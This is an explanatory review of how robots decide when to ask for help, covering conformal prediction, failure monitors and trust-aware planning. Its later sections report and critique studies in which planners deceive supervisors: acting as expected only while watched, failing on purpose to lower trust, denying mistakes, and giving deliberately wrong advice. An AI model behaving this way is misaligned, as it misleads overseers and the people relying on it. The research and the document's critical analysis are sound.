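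A robot that doesn't know which glass a person means can ask, but if its problem is a weak grip, a demonstration of a better one would help more. These cases can overlap, since an unfamiliar scene often exposes a missing skill. The robot can resolve some doubts without a person, such as by using its camera to check whether a glass is wet. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that operate computers and robots, adds that the choice between acting, looking again and asking depends on the consequences of a mistake. Slight doubt may be acceptable when the robot can undo the action but unacceptable when it can't.

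### Why a model's own confidence is a poor guide

The simplest rule is to ask whenever the model's confidence is low. Language models and many VLAs produce probabilities along with their outputs, but these often don't match how frequently the outputs are right.

When a language model plans in words, sentence length distorts the probabilities it assigns to possible plans. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so "take the glass" can score higher than "take the wine glass next to the fish" just because it is shorter. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, but a model may favour particular letters. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B.

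Newer language models still seldom ask for help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three of them on placing pieces by following instructions that were sometimes ambiguous. When the models worked from images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 asked so rarely that the experiment couldn't show whether they asked at the right times.

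A VLA's probabilities are about single movements, some of which don't affect whether the task succeeds. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) give the example of an arm moving with an empty gripper. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the empty gripper at random, a VLA that imitates them will be very unsure about the gripper and still finish the task. According to *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), scores computed from one model mainly reflect the spread of its own predictions, so they are a poor test of whether the situation is unfamiliar. Disagreement between two separately trained models is a more direct test.

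Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured how well raw probabilities pick out runs that will fail. Their measure is the chance that a failed run gets a worse score than a successful one, which is 50% for random guessing. Across three VLAs, results for five simple scores ranged from 40% to 63% on new tasks. In *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), the same kind of score reached 83% with one VLA and 49% with another. A raw score may therefore work, but a designer has to check it on each model.

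A second network can learn to do better. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained one to estimate, from the run so far, the probability that the robot will finish its task. If h_t is the run up to step t, f is the estimate and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, training minimises

Σ ( f(h_t) − f(h_{t+1}) )² + ( f(h_T) − y )²,

where the sum covers every step before the last one, T. The last estimate moves towards the actual outcome, and each earlier estimate moves towards the one after it. With nothing but a VLA's action probabilities as input, this raised the figure for one simulated set of new tasks to 73%. On a real arm, the best version, which also had access to the VLA's internal features, reached 68%. It would still score almost one in three pairs of runs the wrong way round.

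Good calibration alone wouldn't solve the problem. If 60% of glasses are dry, the arm that lifts 95% of dry glasses and 40% of wet ones succeeds 73% of the time overall. A display that always read "73%" would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which glasses to lift themselves. This weakness shows up in the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better. The constant display scores 0.20, while one that reads 95% for dry glasses and 40% for wet ones scores 0.12.

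A robot also cannot judge its chance of completing a task from its confidence in each step alone. Suppose each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success. If the errors are independent, the robot completes the task about 60% of the time. The figure could be as high as 95% if the errors occur in the same runs, and it is 50% if no two errors ever occur in the same run. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied this problem in software agents that worked for up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

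### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not adjust a model's confidence, but sets the threshold from the model's past performance. Ren and colleagues introduced it to planning with language models in a system called KnowNo. The LLM proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each letter is used as its confidence in that option.

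The designer then does the following:

1. Collect N tasks like those the robot will face, and mark the correct option in each.
2. For each task, calculate a score of 1 minus the rating of the correct option. A high score means the model gave the right answer a low rating.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate ε. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
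4. On a new task, keep every option with a rating of at least 1 − q. These options are the prediction set.
5. If the set has exactly one option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks.

With 19 calibration tasks and an error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the 18th smallest score sets the threshold. The table shows the outcome for two possible values of q if the person then says "take my glass".

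| Option | Rating | If q = 0.82, keep 0.18 and above | If q = 0.60, keep 0.40 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the wine glass | 0.55 | Keep | Keep |
| Take the tumbler | 0.30 | Keep | Drop |
| Take both glasses | 0.08 | Drop | Drop |
| Take the bottle | 0.05 | Drop | Drop |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | Drop | Drop |

Given the same ratings, the robot asks whether the person means the wine glass or the tumbler if q is 0.82, but takes the wine glass if q is 0.60. The higher q means that the model has more often given correct answers a low rating, so the robot can't rule out the tumbler.

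The guarantee assumes that the new task comes from the same source as the 19 old ones. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The prediction set misses the correct option only if the new score ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance of happening.

This argument holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model has larger prediction sets, so the robot asks for help more often. In one comparison with a target of 85% success, Ren and colleagues found that their system asked in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM-2L and in 86% with GPT-3.5. The designer chooses an error rate and the data determine the threshold, whereas BALI's rule for asking questions requires somebody to choose a penalty for interruption.

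Nineteen tasks are enough to show how the method works but too few to rely on. The 10% error rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected, and one lucky set can make the model look better than it is. With 19 tasks, there is about an 8% chance that the true success rate is below 80%, and a 1% chance that it is below 70%. Ren and colleagues use 400 tasks and tighten the threshold slightly, so that the promised rate holds for 99% of calibration sets.

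### Tasks with several steps

The ranking argument no longer holds if the robot plans step by step, because each step changes what the robot sees next. Calibrating each step separately to a 10% error rate would also allow an overall error rate of up to 30% over three steps.

Ren and colleagues solve both problems by treating a whole task as one case. The task's score is 1 minus the lowest rating the model gave the correct option at any step. If the correct options in a three-step task were rated 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35, the score would be 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The designer finds q from these scores, and the robot applies the same threshold at every step. A threshold low enough for the step with the lowest rating is also low enough for the others, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

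KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than a simpler method that adds options in order of rating until the ratings sum to the target. In one experiment, a real arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and the LLM had information about only some of those preferences. The target was 75%. With KnowNo, the arm completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

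KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of those trials. The researchers made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions should ask less often. Even so, this kind of guarantee is of little use if nobody is available to answer.

The guarantee also covers only the choice of step. It assumes that the text given to the LLM describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with an 85% target completed 76% of its tasks.

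### When none of the options will work

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any step. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), rates movements that the robot could actually make. Much as in Wu and colleagues' check on outcomes, a vision-language model rates the predicted results of ten candidate movements against the instruction. UPS gets the predictions from a world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras would show, and adds the option "none of the above". A conformal threshold decides which options stay:

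- If one movement stays, the robot carries it out.
- If several options stay, it asks a question, rewrites the instruction using the answer and rates the options again.
- If only "none of the above" stays, it asks a person to steer the arm, and learns from the correction.

The robot can therefore tell an ambiguous instruction from a missing skill, but the vision-language model is often too confident to do this well. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the user wants a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten candidates put it in the right-hand hole. If the model simply rates the options, it strongly favours that hole, even though the user may be left-handed.

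Yuan and colleagues have the model list what the user might mean before it rates anything. With L for the instruction, θ for a possible meaning and y for an option,

P(y | L) = Σ P(y | θ) P(θ | L),

where the sum runs over the meanings. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 to a right-handed user, the right-hand hole gets 0.8 and "none of the above" gets 0.2. With a threshold of 0.15, both stay and the robot asks. General step-by-step reasoning worked much worse. It often made the model see ambiguity everywhere, so that the robot asked a question nearly every time.

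UPS is also stricter than KnowNo about instructions with more than one acceptable answer. KnowNo requires its prediction set to include at least one of them, while UPS requires all of them. If told to "move the cup to a bin" when there are two bins, a robot using UPS should ask which one. The person has to answer an extra question, but the robot doesn't guess at a preference they haven't stated.

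Yuan and colleagues calibrated UPS on 80 cases with a target of 85%, then tested it on a simulated task and two tasks with a real arm. In one of the real-arm tasks, the arm put a cup into one of two bins. On 20 ambiguous instructions, the control network alone succeeded 35% of the time. A version that chose among candidates without calibration succeeded 50% of the time and carried out a wrong action 40% of the time. UPS raised success to 65% and cut wrong actions to 10%.

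After the robot learned from people's corrections, its success on these instructions rose to 80%, but wrong actions also rose, to 20%. That is a difference of two trials, so it may be chance. The increase is still worth watching, because a more capable robot may also ask for help less often in cases where it should. Over clear and ambiguous instructions together, the robot reached the 85% target on the cup task but fell somewhat short on the other two, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects.

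UPS also needed less human input than two older methods. In one, a person watches and intervenes when they choose. In the other, the robot asks for a correction when several copies of its control network disagree. The table shows the average share of each run that needed human input.

| Task | UPS | Person decides when to intervene | Robot asks when its networks disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
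| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut onto a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

These figures count a question as a single time step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering an arm. Answering probably takes more effort than that for someone who has to stop what they are doing and look at the table. The comparison also leaves out the effort of watching, which is the main burden on a person who has to decide when to intervene.

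### Setting the threshold by whole-task failures

A VLA makes many small movements in a task, and nobody can label the correct option for each. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on whether the whole task fails. Its system, R2-VLA, gives a VLA four recorded demonstrations that resemble the current scene. A small added network predicts how far the VLA's next movement will be from an expert's. If the prediction is above a threshold λ, the robot asks for help and the expert chooses the movement; otherwise, the robot acts on its own.

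To choose λ, the designer takes ten candidate values and runs the robot on every calibration task with each. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 10% and the robot fails 4 of 100 trials with one candidate. That looks safe, but a robot with a true failure rate of 10% could have been lucky. The probability of such luck is

p = Pr(B ≤ 4) ≈ 0.024,

where B is the number of failures in 100 independent trials that each fail with probability 0.1. If the designer had tested only this threshold, 0.024 would be below the usual limit of 0.05 and the threshold would pass.

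With ten candidate thresholds, any of them could pass by luck. If the tests were independent and all ten thresholds were only just unsafe, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 40%. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the limit by the number of candidates, which gives 0.005. A threshold with four failures no longer passes, nor does one with three (p = 0.008), but one with two still does (p = 0.002). The designer then picks the passing threshold that leads to the fewest requests for help.

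The test requires many trials. Liu and colleagues mention a run of 50 trials without a failure, which gives p = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0052. With ten candidates, that is slightly above the limit, so the threshold would still fail the test. For a failure rate of 1%, a threshold would need 528 consecutive trials without a failure to pass.

Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA with three VLAs on four sets of simulated tasks.

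| VLA | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Share of decisions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The system met its target in 11 of 12 combinations and missed the other by about one percentage point. The timing of its requests for help affected how often it succeeded. When π0-FAST asked equally often but at random moments, it succeeded only 65.5% of the time. When it used the spread of its action probabilities to decide when to ask, it succeeded 70.2% of the time but asked on 59.1% of decisions.

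However, the targets were modest, ranging from 65% to 80% on three sets of tasks and from 35% to 40% on the set with the longest tasks. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST asked for help on 66% of decisions and still completed only 43% of tasks. The "expert" was another trained network, whose mistakes may explain some of the failures. No person could answer requests at that rate, and frequent requests might also affect how much someone trusts the robot.

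More calibration data reduces the number of requests for help, because stronger evidence lets the test approve less cautious thresholds. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of calibration trials from 50 to 400, π0-FAST's requests fell from 55.1% to 45.9% of decisions, while its success rate stayed about the same. The standard set-up ran 200 calibration tasks at each of ten thresholds, or 2,000 runs in total. If each run took a minute, a real robot would need more than 33 hours, with an expert on call throughout.

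### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

Neither UPS nor R2-VLA directly checks whether a scene resembles the robot's training. Lyu and colleagues' SentryVLA does, by comparing the VLA's internal state z with its states during successful runs. If μ is the average of those states and Σ describes how they vary, the distance is

D = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ].

For a single measurement, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If a gripper is 5 cm above its average height, D is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 10 cm, but 5 when it is 1 cm. The robot pauses when D exceeds a threshold.

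Lyu and colleagues tested a real robot arm on tasks at the edge of its workspace. The arm triggered its protective stop in all 20 trials without the monitor, but in four with it, halting early in the other 16. Across 240 ordinary runs on the same arm, the distance ranked failures as worse than successes 91% of the time.

In simulation, it scored 97% on one set of new tasks but only 58%, 60% and 71% on the other three. This may be partly because a robot can fail in a situation that looks normal. For example, an arm can pick up the wrong glass in good light while its situation stays close to its training data throughout.

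Lyu and colleagues also show that a robot can sometimes reduce its errors without stopping. SentryVLA generates ten candidate movements and carries out the one it predicts is closest to what an expert would do. This raised the success rate on one set of simulated tasks from 56% to 73%.

A monitor can also come with a conformal guarantee, but a supervisor needs to know what it covers. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set the threshold from successful runs, so that no more than a chosen share of future successes will trigger an alarm. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures.

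### What the guarantees depend on

All these guarantees require new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. If a designer calibrates the table-clearing robot on weekday lunches and the household then gives a party, the new scores are no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Lyu and colleagues therefore limit their conformal claims to conditions like those of the calibration data. The robot's learning can also break the assumption, because it changes how the robot behaves. Yuan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both recalibrate after the robot learns from corrections.

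KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. If a robot asks for help in 67% of its tasks and the helper is wrong 5% of the time, a promised success rate of 85% falls to about 82%. A wrong answer can make a robot behave worse even when it asks a sensible question at the right time. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a driverless Waymo car that stopped near a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

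A robot can decide when to ask for help by modeling the helper as well as the task. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) treats the decision as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether their help is likely to improve progress. The robot predicts how the task will go with and without help, and is meant to ask only when help is likely to be beneficial. A robot with such a model could wait instead of asking a remote assistant who has a poor view of the road.

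Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantees apply only to the average over tasks. Suppose 90% of the objects on the table are bottles and 10% are wine glasses. A robot that always chose correctly with bottles and never with glasses would meet a 90% target. Every mistake counts equally toward the target, although dropping a glass carries a 9-point penalty and dropping a bottle carries none.

The average also covers tasks where the robot asked for help. If a robot with an 85% target asks in 67% of its tasks, it acts alone in the other 33%. The guarantee allows it to fail in 15% of all tasks, and in the worst case all of those failures could occur when it acts alone. It would then fail in about 45% of the tasks where it didn't ask. The real figure is probably much lower, but a supervisor who sees "85%" on a display shouldn't read it as the robot's success rate when it acts without asking.

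A designer can calibrate separately for the objects that matter most and set a stricter error rate for them, but this takes more data. For example, a conformal guarantee of an error rate of at most 1% for wine glasses needs at least 99 calibration tasks that involve them. With exactly 99, the task on which the model did worst would set the threshold.

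## Can a robot plan around a person's trust, and should it?

Whether a person lets a robot finish an action depends partly on what they have already seen it do. The table-clearing arm can therefore influence whether the person will let it clear the wine glass by choosing what to pick up first. To plan that choice, the arm has to estimate the person's trust and predict how each action will change that trust. Such planning can prevent needless interventions, but it can also lead a robot to mislead people. In one simulation, the best policy was to drop bottles on purpose.

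### Trust as a hidden variable

In Chen and colleagues' trust-POMDP, the person's trust is a hidden variable on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot chooses actions to maximise the team's score, not the person's trust.

One part of the model describes how trust changes. After an event e, such as a success with a bottle or an intervention on the glass, the new level follows a normal distribution:

θ′ ~ N(α_e θ + β_e, σ_e).

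The average new trust level is therefore a straight-line function of the old one, with a different line for each event. Chen and colleagues fitted these lines to data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the arm, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust on a standard questionnaire after each object. Trust rose after a success, fell after a failure, and stayed level or fell slightly after an intervention. A failure reduced trust more when trust was higher beforehand.

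The other part links trust to interventions. With S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the person's estimate that the robot will succeed with object j is

b = S(γ_j θ + η_j),

and the probability that they stay put is

P = S(b × score for success + (1 − b) × score for failure).

This is the Boltzmann-rational choice between letting the robot try and stepping in, where stepping in scores 0. The table shows what the second formula gives when growing trust raises the person's estimate of success from 0.6 to 0.9.

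| Object | Probability of staying put, b = 0.6 | Probability of staying put, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Fish can | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Wine glass | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Trust has little effect on whether a person intervenes when the robot handles a bottle but a large effect when it handles the glass, so the robot does better by leaving the glass until trust has grown. The formula is crude when the stakes are low. Under it, even someone certain that the robot will succeed with a bottle refrains from intervening only 73% of the time, because only one point is at stake.

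The evidence that trust belongs in the model is thin. Chen and colleagues compared the model with a trust-free version, in which b is fixed for each object. The log-likelihood, which is closer to zero for a better fit, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. But the trust-based version uses six coefficients for the person's estimates, while the trust-free one uses three. The Akaike information criterion, a common correction for extra coefficients, deducts one unit for each, which would cancel almost all of the 3.03-unit advantage.

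### What happened at the table

Chen and colleagues then compared two robots, each planning with a different version of the model. The trust-free robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. The arm never failed in either study, so every intervention lost points.

| Reduction in interventions with the trust-aware robot | Online videos (201 people) | Real arm (20 people) |
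|---|---|---|
| Fish can | 54% | 100% |
| Wine glass | 31% | 71% |

Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both studies, but average trust in the two robots did not differ significantly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because early successes raise trust more than later ones. Many people stopped the trust-free robot when it reached for the glass, but those who let it continue saw an impressive success at the start.

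So the trust-aware robot did better because it left the risky objects until after people had seen it work. A robot with a fixed rule to clear the safest objects first might have done just as well, but neither study included one. The results are good evidence for clearing safe objects first, but much weaker evidence that a robot needs to infer trust.

### How quickly trust recovers

Other models differ mainly in what they use as evidence of trust and how they represent changes in trust. OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015, also treats trust as a hidden variable. It estimates trust in real time from the robot's performance, the person's interventions and occasional direct ratings.

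*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) models trust as a Beta distribution, which needs only two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Average trust is α / (α + β). In the simulations, each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β, because failures affect people more. If α is 100 and β is 50, trust is 0.67. One failure lowers it to 100 / 170 = 0.59, and the robot then needs four successes in a row to bring it back to 140 / 210 = 0.67. As the totals grow, each new event changes trust less.

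### Asking for help when trust is low

Chen and colleagues' robot arm could only choose which object to reach for. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies a robot that could also ask for help. Participants supervised a simulated mobile robot that collected objects from shelves. It succeeded with 97% of the objects that were easy to reach and 75% of those that obstacles made hard to reach. For each object, the robot could try by itself or ask the person to steer its arm with a joystick. A success scored 3 points, a failure −4, a request for help 1 and an interruption by the person 0.

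In this model, trust is either high or low. Mangalindan and colleagues used the choices of 33 people, each of whom supervised 71 attempts, to estimate how trust changes.

| Event | Chance that trust is high afterwards, if it was high | Chance that trust is high afterwards, if it was low |
|---|---|---|
| Success, easy object | 1 | 0 |
| Failure, easy object | 0.29 | 0 |
| Request for help, easy object | 1 | 0 |
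| Success, hard object | 1 | 0.64 |
| Failure, hard object | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Request for help, hard object | 1 | 0.13 |

People let the robot try almost every easy object, regardless of how much they trusted it. They let it try a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low.

If b is the robot's belief that trust is high, then after each event

b′ = P(high | high, event) × b + P(high | low, event) × (1 − b).

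The estimated starting belief is 0.82. Suppose that the robot fails with a hard object:

b′ = 0.67 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.18 = 0.57.

The best policy that Mangalindan and colleagues computed never asks for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asks unless b is above about 0.73, so the robot asks for help with the next hard object:

b′ = 1 × 0.57 + 0.13 × 0.43 = 0.63.

Three more requests raise the belief to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.75, and the robot then tries the next hard object by itself. Successes with easy objects in between leave the belief unchanged.

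A robot that considered only the next object would use practically the same threshold. If the person lets it try a hard object, the attempt earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking earns 1 point, so trying is better when the person is more than 80% likely to allow it, which is the case when b is above (0.80 − 0.43) / (0.94 − 0.43) = 0.73. The policy works mostly by predicting interruptions, and the prospect of building trust for later seems to have hardly affected it.

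In a second experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues analysed data from 18 people who worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. People also rated their trust higher after working with the trust-aware robot (50.7 out of 100, compared with 44.9).

The comparison favored the trust-aware robot because the other robot never asked for help. On average, the other robot expected 1.02 points from attempting a hard object and 1 point from asking. That calculation assumed that people would interrupt 18.5% of attempts at hard objects. If the assumed rate had been just over 20%, the same rule would have made the robot ask about every hard object. The experiment shows that asking sometimes beat never asking, but not that timing the requests by trust beats asking about every hard object.

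The estimates for people with low trust are also very uncertain, probably because the robot rarely met such people. The estimated 0.13 chance that a request restores trust has an error of 0.17. If the true chance were 0.30, two requests would be enough in the example. If it were 0, the belief would stay at 0.57 and the robot would ask about every hard object from then on.

The update also discards evidence by treating an interruption as just another failure, which would lower a belief of 0.57 to 0.43. But people with low trust are almost ten times as likely to interrupt an attempt at a hard object, so by Bayes' rule the interruption alone should lower the belief to about 0.12.

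The two models differ on whether easy successes build trust. Chen and colleagues' robot builds trust by moving bottles, while in Mangalindan and colleagues' model a success with an easy object never raises trust that is low. A model with only two levels of trust can't show gradual growth, which may explain part of the difference. It may also be that easy successes reassure someone who has never seen the robot work, but not someone who has just seen it fail. A designer who plans to use easy tasks to repair trust after a failure should first test whether they do.

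### Behaving as expected until nobody is watching

Trust also affects whether a supervisor watches the robot. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) studied a robot whose map differs from its supervisor's. For each task, the robot can follow an explicable plan, which the supervisor expects, or a more efficient plan that looks wrong on the supervisor's map. A supervisor who sees the more efficient plan may stop the robot and lose trust in it. A supervisor who isn't watching sees only that the robot finished the task, and trusts it more.

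The robot treats four levels of trust as the states of a Markov decision process and chooses a type of plan for each. Under most settings, the best policy was to follow the plan the supervisor expects at the three lower levels and the plan that takes less effort at the highest, where the supervisor seldom watches.

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly engineering and computer science students, and assigned each to one of four robots for ten rounds. In every round, people could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. The combined cost of the robot's plans and the person's watching was significantly lower with the trust-aware robot than with one that always did what people expected. In the last round, trust on a 0-to-1 scale averaged 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose plans at random and 0.39 with one that always took the lower-cost plan.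 The analysis left out people who watched in three rounds or fewer, who may have included some of the most trusting supervisors.

This policy should worry a supervisor, even though it saved effort. People come to trust the robot because of plans that it then stops using when they are least likely to notice. Zahedi and colleagues accept this because they assume the robot's map is correct, so nothing goes wrong when nobody is watching. For cases where the map might be wrong, they suggest a large penalty for unobserved failures, so that the robot doesn't encourage complete trust. Real robots seldom have a map that is certain to be correct, so most designers would need that penalty.

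### Trust as a target

In Chen and colleagues' planner, trust matters only for its effect on the score, but a designer can also make trust a requirement. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2024) planned routes for a self-driving car that had to visit certain junctions, keep the driver's trust above the lowest level, and arrive with at least an even chance that trust was 6 or 7 out of 7. They tested the routes with 21 people in a driving simulator. The trust-aware routes met the requirements in 85% of cases, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes, and average trust was 4.6 compared with 4.4. The gains were small, and the requirement for high trust on arrival applies whether or not the car deserves that trust.

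A trust target can also reward dishonesty. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model like Mangalindan and colleagues' to data from people who worked with a delivery robot. It found that a long explanation was the most effective way to repair low trust, but that denying a failure was the best way to avoid losing trust afterward. A planner rewarded only for trust would therefore learn to deny its mistakes. The researchers planned to compute a trust-management policy from the model but had not yet tested one on people.

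Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, tested a planner that weighs trust against influence. Drivers who learn that a robot car always gives way may stop letting it merge. Earlier planners prevented this by making the car unpredictable. BAIT adds up two costs,

β × (loss of influence) + (1 − β) × (loss of trust),

where β is now a weight between 0 and 1, and treats unpredictable driving as a loss of trust. In a study with people, its performance was comparable to that of planners that relied on unpredictability, and users trusted it significantly more. This suggests that a robot can keep some influence over people without being erratic. It does not settle whether the robot should be shaping their beliefs in the first place.

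### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also simulated an arm that drops the wine glass nine times in ten. With this arm, the person should intervene, and the danger is that they trust it too much. The researchers allowed the arm to fail deliberately with any object and cut the score for clearing a bottle from 1 to 0.3.

The resulting policy starts with the fish can to test the person's trust. If the person intervenes, their trust is probably low already, and the arm continues without failing on purpose. If they don't, the arm deliberately fails with the bottles before reaching for the glass, by which time the person is likely to intervene. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust.

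The result follows from the scores. If the person lets the arm take the glass, the expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8. Failing with three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, so it raises the total expected score if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to intervene on the glass. If the bottles were worth their original 1 point each, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

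Chen and colleagues did not test this policy on people. Some participants who supplied data for the model watched videos of failures, but no planner had chosen those failures to lower their trust.

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) came closer to a test with people. Ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. In some trials, the robot unbalanced the pendulum at the start to make the person do more of the work. People did do more, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. Their agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright also fell from 5.6 to 3.5 out of 7, although that was its goal. Yet they felt they understood the robot about as well as before, so they had no reason to question their mistake.

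### The charge of manipulation

An arm that drops bottles on purpose misleads the person into thinking it is bad at handling bottles, so that they will act correctly when it reaches for the glass. Chen and colleagues' model can't represent trust in the arm's handling of bottles separately from trust in its handling of the glass, because it uses a single number for trust in the whole robot, a limitation they acknowledge. A supervisor misled in this way may keep stopping the arm when it reaches for bottles.

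The policy therefore doesn't calibrate trust in the sense that matters to a supervisor. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), people need to recognise when a system is reliable and when it isn't, and a shift in their average trust doesn't achieve that. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter definition, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A staged failure can't meet that condition, even if it produces the right level of trust.

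There is also an objection that doesn't depend on results. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts deceptive robots as a problem partly because they may violate the Kantian requirement of respect for humanity. On this view, the person at the table is entitled to decide about the glass based on the facts. The robot predicts that it will probably drop the glass, but it stages a performance instead of telling them.

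If people discovered the deception, it would make matters worse. Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect a robot to deceive them, and the policy works only while that is true. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) tested deception through the displays that vehicles use to signal to people nearby. Participants who knew that deception was possible trusted the displays significantly less, whether or not any took place.

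In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (Jelínek and Fischer, 2023), a small humanoid robot turned against its human teammate during a guessing game, for example by being mean. Trust in the robot's moral qualities fell significantly, but the drop in trust in its performance was not significant. The analysis covered only 14 people, and open hostility differs from a faked mistake. Still, the result suggests that a person who sees through a staged failure may doubt the robot's honesty more than its ability.

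A robot can also end up manipulating people without its designer intending it. Guo and colleagues simulated a robot that advises a soldier whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. When the planner assumed that people with low trust do the opposite of what it recommends, it deliberately gave them wrong advice. It even favoured lowering their trust further, because someone who reliably does the opposite is as easy to steer as someone who obeys. When the planner assumed instead that distrustful people use their own judgement, misleading them had no benefit. The wrong assumption also lowered the robot's score. In one set of runs, the simulated person started with low trust and ignored the robot's advice instead of reversing it. The manipulative planner averaged −803 points in these runs, compared with −727 for a planner with the right assumption.

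### The case for preventing over-trust

The best defence of deliberate failure is that a minor failure prevents a worse outcome, since a few dropped bottles matter much less than a broken glass. The robot and the person also want the same thing, unlike a salesperson and a customer. Some researchers accept deception on such grounds. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) describes a field divided over whether deception undermines users or can be permissible and even beneficial. It discusses a robot that deceives an older adult to keep them sorting their pills.

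Full openness doesn't always help a team, either. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) found, in studies with 43 people, that teams in short interactions earned more when the robot's actions withheld information. People rated these robots about as highly as transparent ones. This result supports withholding information more than it supports faking a failure, which gives a person false beliefs rather than incomplete ones.

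Defenders can also point out that honest warnings often fail. *CRiDiT* (2026), a test of trust calibration in AI systems, found that a fixed warning had almost no observable effect by itself. When the system's performance got worse, participants left their trust unchanged on 16 of 25 occasions. The experimenters chose when to show other prompts, so the study can't establish what works better, but it gives designers little reason to rely on a fixed warning.

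Shill, Hakim and Dey (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality*, found in a survey that people trusted robots more when the robots acknowledged errors or limitations. This need not defeat the purpose of stating limits if trust is specific to a task, though it would seem to if trust were a single number. A person can think better of a robot for admitting that it drops glasses and still take the glass themselves.

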